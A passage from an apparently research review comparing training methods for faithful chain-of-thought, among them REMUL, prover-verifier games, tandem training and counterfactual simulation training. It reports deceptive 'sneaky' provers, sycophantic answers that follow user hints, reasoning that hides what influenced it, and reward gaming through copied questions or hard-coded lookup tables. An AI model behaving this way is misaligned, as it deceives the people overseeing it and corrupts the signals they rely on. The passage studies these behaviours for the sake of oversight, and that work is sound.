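| Three copies of the speaker | 33.6% | 57.3% | 35.4% | 68.0% |
| One random model | 29.2% | 56.1% | 32.0% | 68.5% |

The REMUL paper concludes that the method needs several listeners of different types. The evidence for several listeners is fairly good, since accuracy on ZebraLogicBench was 3.7 points lower with only one, about three times the standard error. But using one listener also means three runs per chain instead of nine, which makes the reward noisier. Testing a single listener that finishes each prefix three times would show whether accuracy fell because of the noise or because there were no other listeners.

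The case for using different types of listener is weaker. Copies of the speaker gave almost the same accuracy, and their hint usage was 2.0 and 2.1 points lower on the two benchmarks, which is within the noise. Copies share all the speaker's biases, which is a good theoretical reason to avoid them, but these figures don't show that they do worse.

The choice of training questions also seems to matter. When the researchers trained on FOLIO instead of BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy on FOLIO rose to 83.0%, but hint usage fell to 61.3%, below the untrained model's, and the early-answering AOC was only 0.292. The fall in hint usage amounts to about two chains, but together these results suggest that practice on one kind of problem can improve the answers without making them depend more on the chain.

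### Other rewards that involve a reader

No other group appears to have published a replication of REMUL. The nearest thing to independent support is *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026). In its method, GPT-4o-mini reads a chain twice, with and without the question, and the chain gets a point if both readings lead to the same answer. Before either reading, a program deletes the speaker's answer from the chain, the filter that REMUL lacks.

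Adding this point to a reward for correct answers made a small Qwen model's chains more informative to the reader without lowering the model's accuracy. It also generally raised a measure much like early-answering AOC, so a reward from a reader again made the speaker depend more on its own chain. Rewarding correctness alone lowered that measure on 19 of 40 tasks. The model could have cheated by copying the question into its chain, but the gains remained when the researchers also removed paraphrases of the question.

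A combined reward may have worked here and failed in REMUL because Yu and colleagues compare the reader's two answers with each other and never with the speaker's. The speaker is therefore not rewarded for adopting the answer the reader tends to give, or penalized for a correct answer the reader rarely gives. The models, tasks and readers also differed, so this is only a guess.

They also tried fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, using the opposite setup to REMUL's second stage. They trained the model on reasoning steps written by a stronger model, o3-mini, and left the answers out of the training text. On eight tasks where the model's chains had been almost irrelevant, 64 examples were enough to raise both scores substantially.

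Other methods have the reader judge the chain instead of finishing it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, then earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier also trains on these deceptive solutions, which makes it harder to fool.

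People given 45 seconds to check each solution became less accurate when the model was trained only for correctness, but more accurate over successive rounds of the game. The game also made the model somewhat worse at solving problems, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". REMUL has no sneaky speaker, so it doesn't test whether listeners would follow a persuasive chain of reasoning to a wrong answer. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as whether a reader can check a solution, regardless of how the model arrived at it, and they don't present their method as a test of faithfulness.

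Tandem training is closer to soft execution. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) have a stronger and a weaker model write a solution together, choosing at random which one writes each word. The stronger model is rewarded if the solution is correct. In one experiment, the stronger model began with a special notation for arithmetic that the weaker one didn't use. Within 20 updates, the share of solutions containing this notation fell from 99% to zero, and the stronger model remained more accurate than the weaker one. Because the reward depends on the answer being correct, the training doesn't encourage shared mistakes.

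In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Jiao, Singhal and colleagues applied this to harder mathematics with Qwen3-4B. They measured how often at least one of four attempts was correct, both when the trained model worked alone and when it alternated steps with the untrained model. The pair retained 94.3% of the trained model's solo score after ordinary training and 99.8% after tandem training. The researchers caution that the pair's success doesn't prove that the weaker partner understood the reasoning, because it may have corrected errors or partly solved the problem itself.

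### Rewards that ask about the speaker

The readers above all try to solve or check the problem. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts instead have the reader predict how the speaker would answer a changed version of the question, given the original question and the speaker's chain and answer. For example, suppose the original question includes a hint that the user favors "no". If the speaker answered "no" because of the hint, a faithful chain should let the reader predict that it would answer "yes" without it.

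This comes closer to faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the speaker's behavior determines which prediction is correct. The method's equivalent of the no-prefix baseline is a second reader that sees the answer but not the chain. A chain gets more weight in training if the first reader predicts correctly and the second doesn't. When the first reader fails, the speaker rewrites the chain, and training favors the new version if it lets that reader predict correctly.

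The effects were much larger than REMUL's. On logical entailment problems, readers detected 12% of the cases in which a hint changed GPT-OSS-120B's answer before training and 87% after it, with false alarms below 3%, averaged over five training runs. In one example, the trained model wrote that eating a husband's donut was wrong, then said it would adjust its answer to fit the user's opinion and answered "no". The model was still sycophantic, but it now disclosed this in its reasoning.

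The method improved predictions by at most a few points when the changed questions involved no hints. It also helped little with hints against an option. A score that combines detections and false alarms rose from 53% to 57% for those hints, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favor of an option. The speaker may partly have learned to report the kind of influence it was trained on.

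Jia and colleagues use no reader. In their training, only the chain contributes directly to parameter updates, which is nearly the reverse of REMUL's second stage, where only the answer counts towards the loss. They trained one model on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often as a normally trained model, but when it did, it mentioned the hint in about 90% of its chains. The normally trained model's chains became less open over the course of training. Because the training never rewarded mentioning hints, this result is better evidence of generalization than an improvement on the trained task would be.

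### What an interpreter would reward

The match score would be useless for training if an interpreter replaced the listeners. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, the program's output is the speaker's answer, so any program that runs gets a match. Five working programs would get the same score, so their advantages would all be zero.

When an interpreter runs the reasoning instead of listeners finishing it, the reward has to come from another source, normally whether the output is correct or passes a set of tests. This reward doesn't push the speaker towards the answer listeners favor, and the interpreter shares none of the speaker's biases. But it also doesn't encourage the speaker to explain its reasoning, so a hard-coded answer, or a lookup table like the ones Jia and colleagues found in code repair, can earn as much reward as a real calculation.
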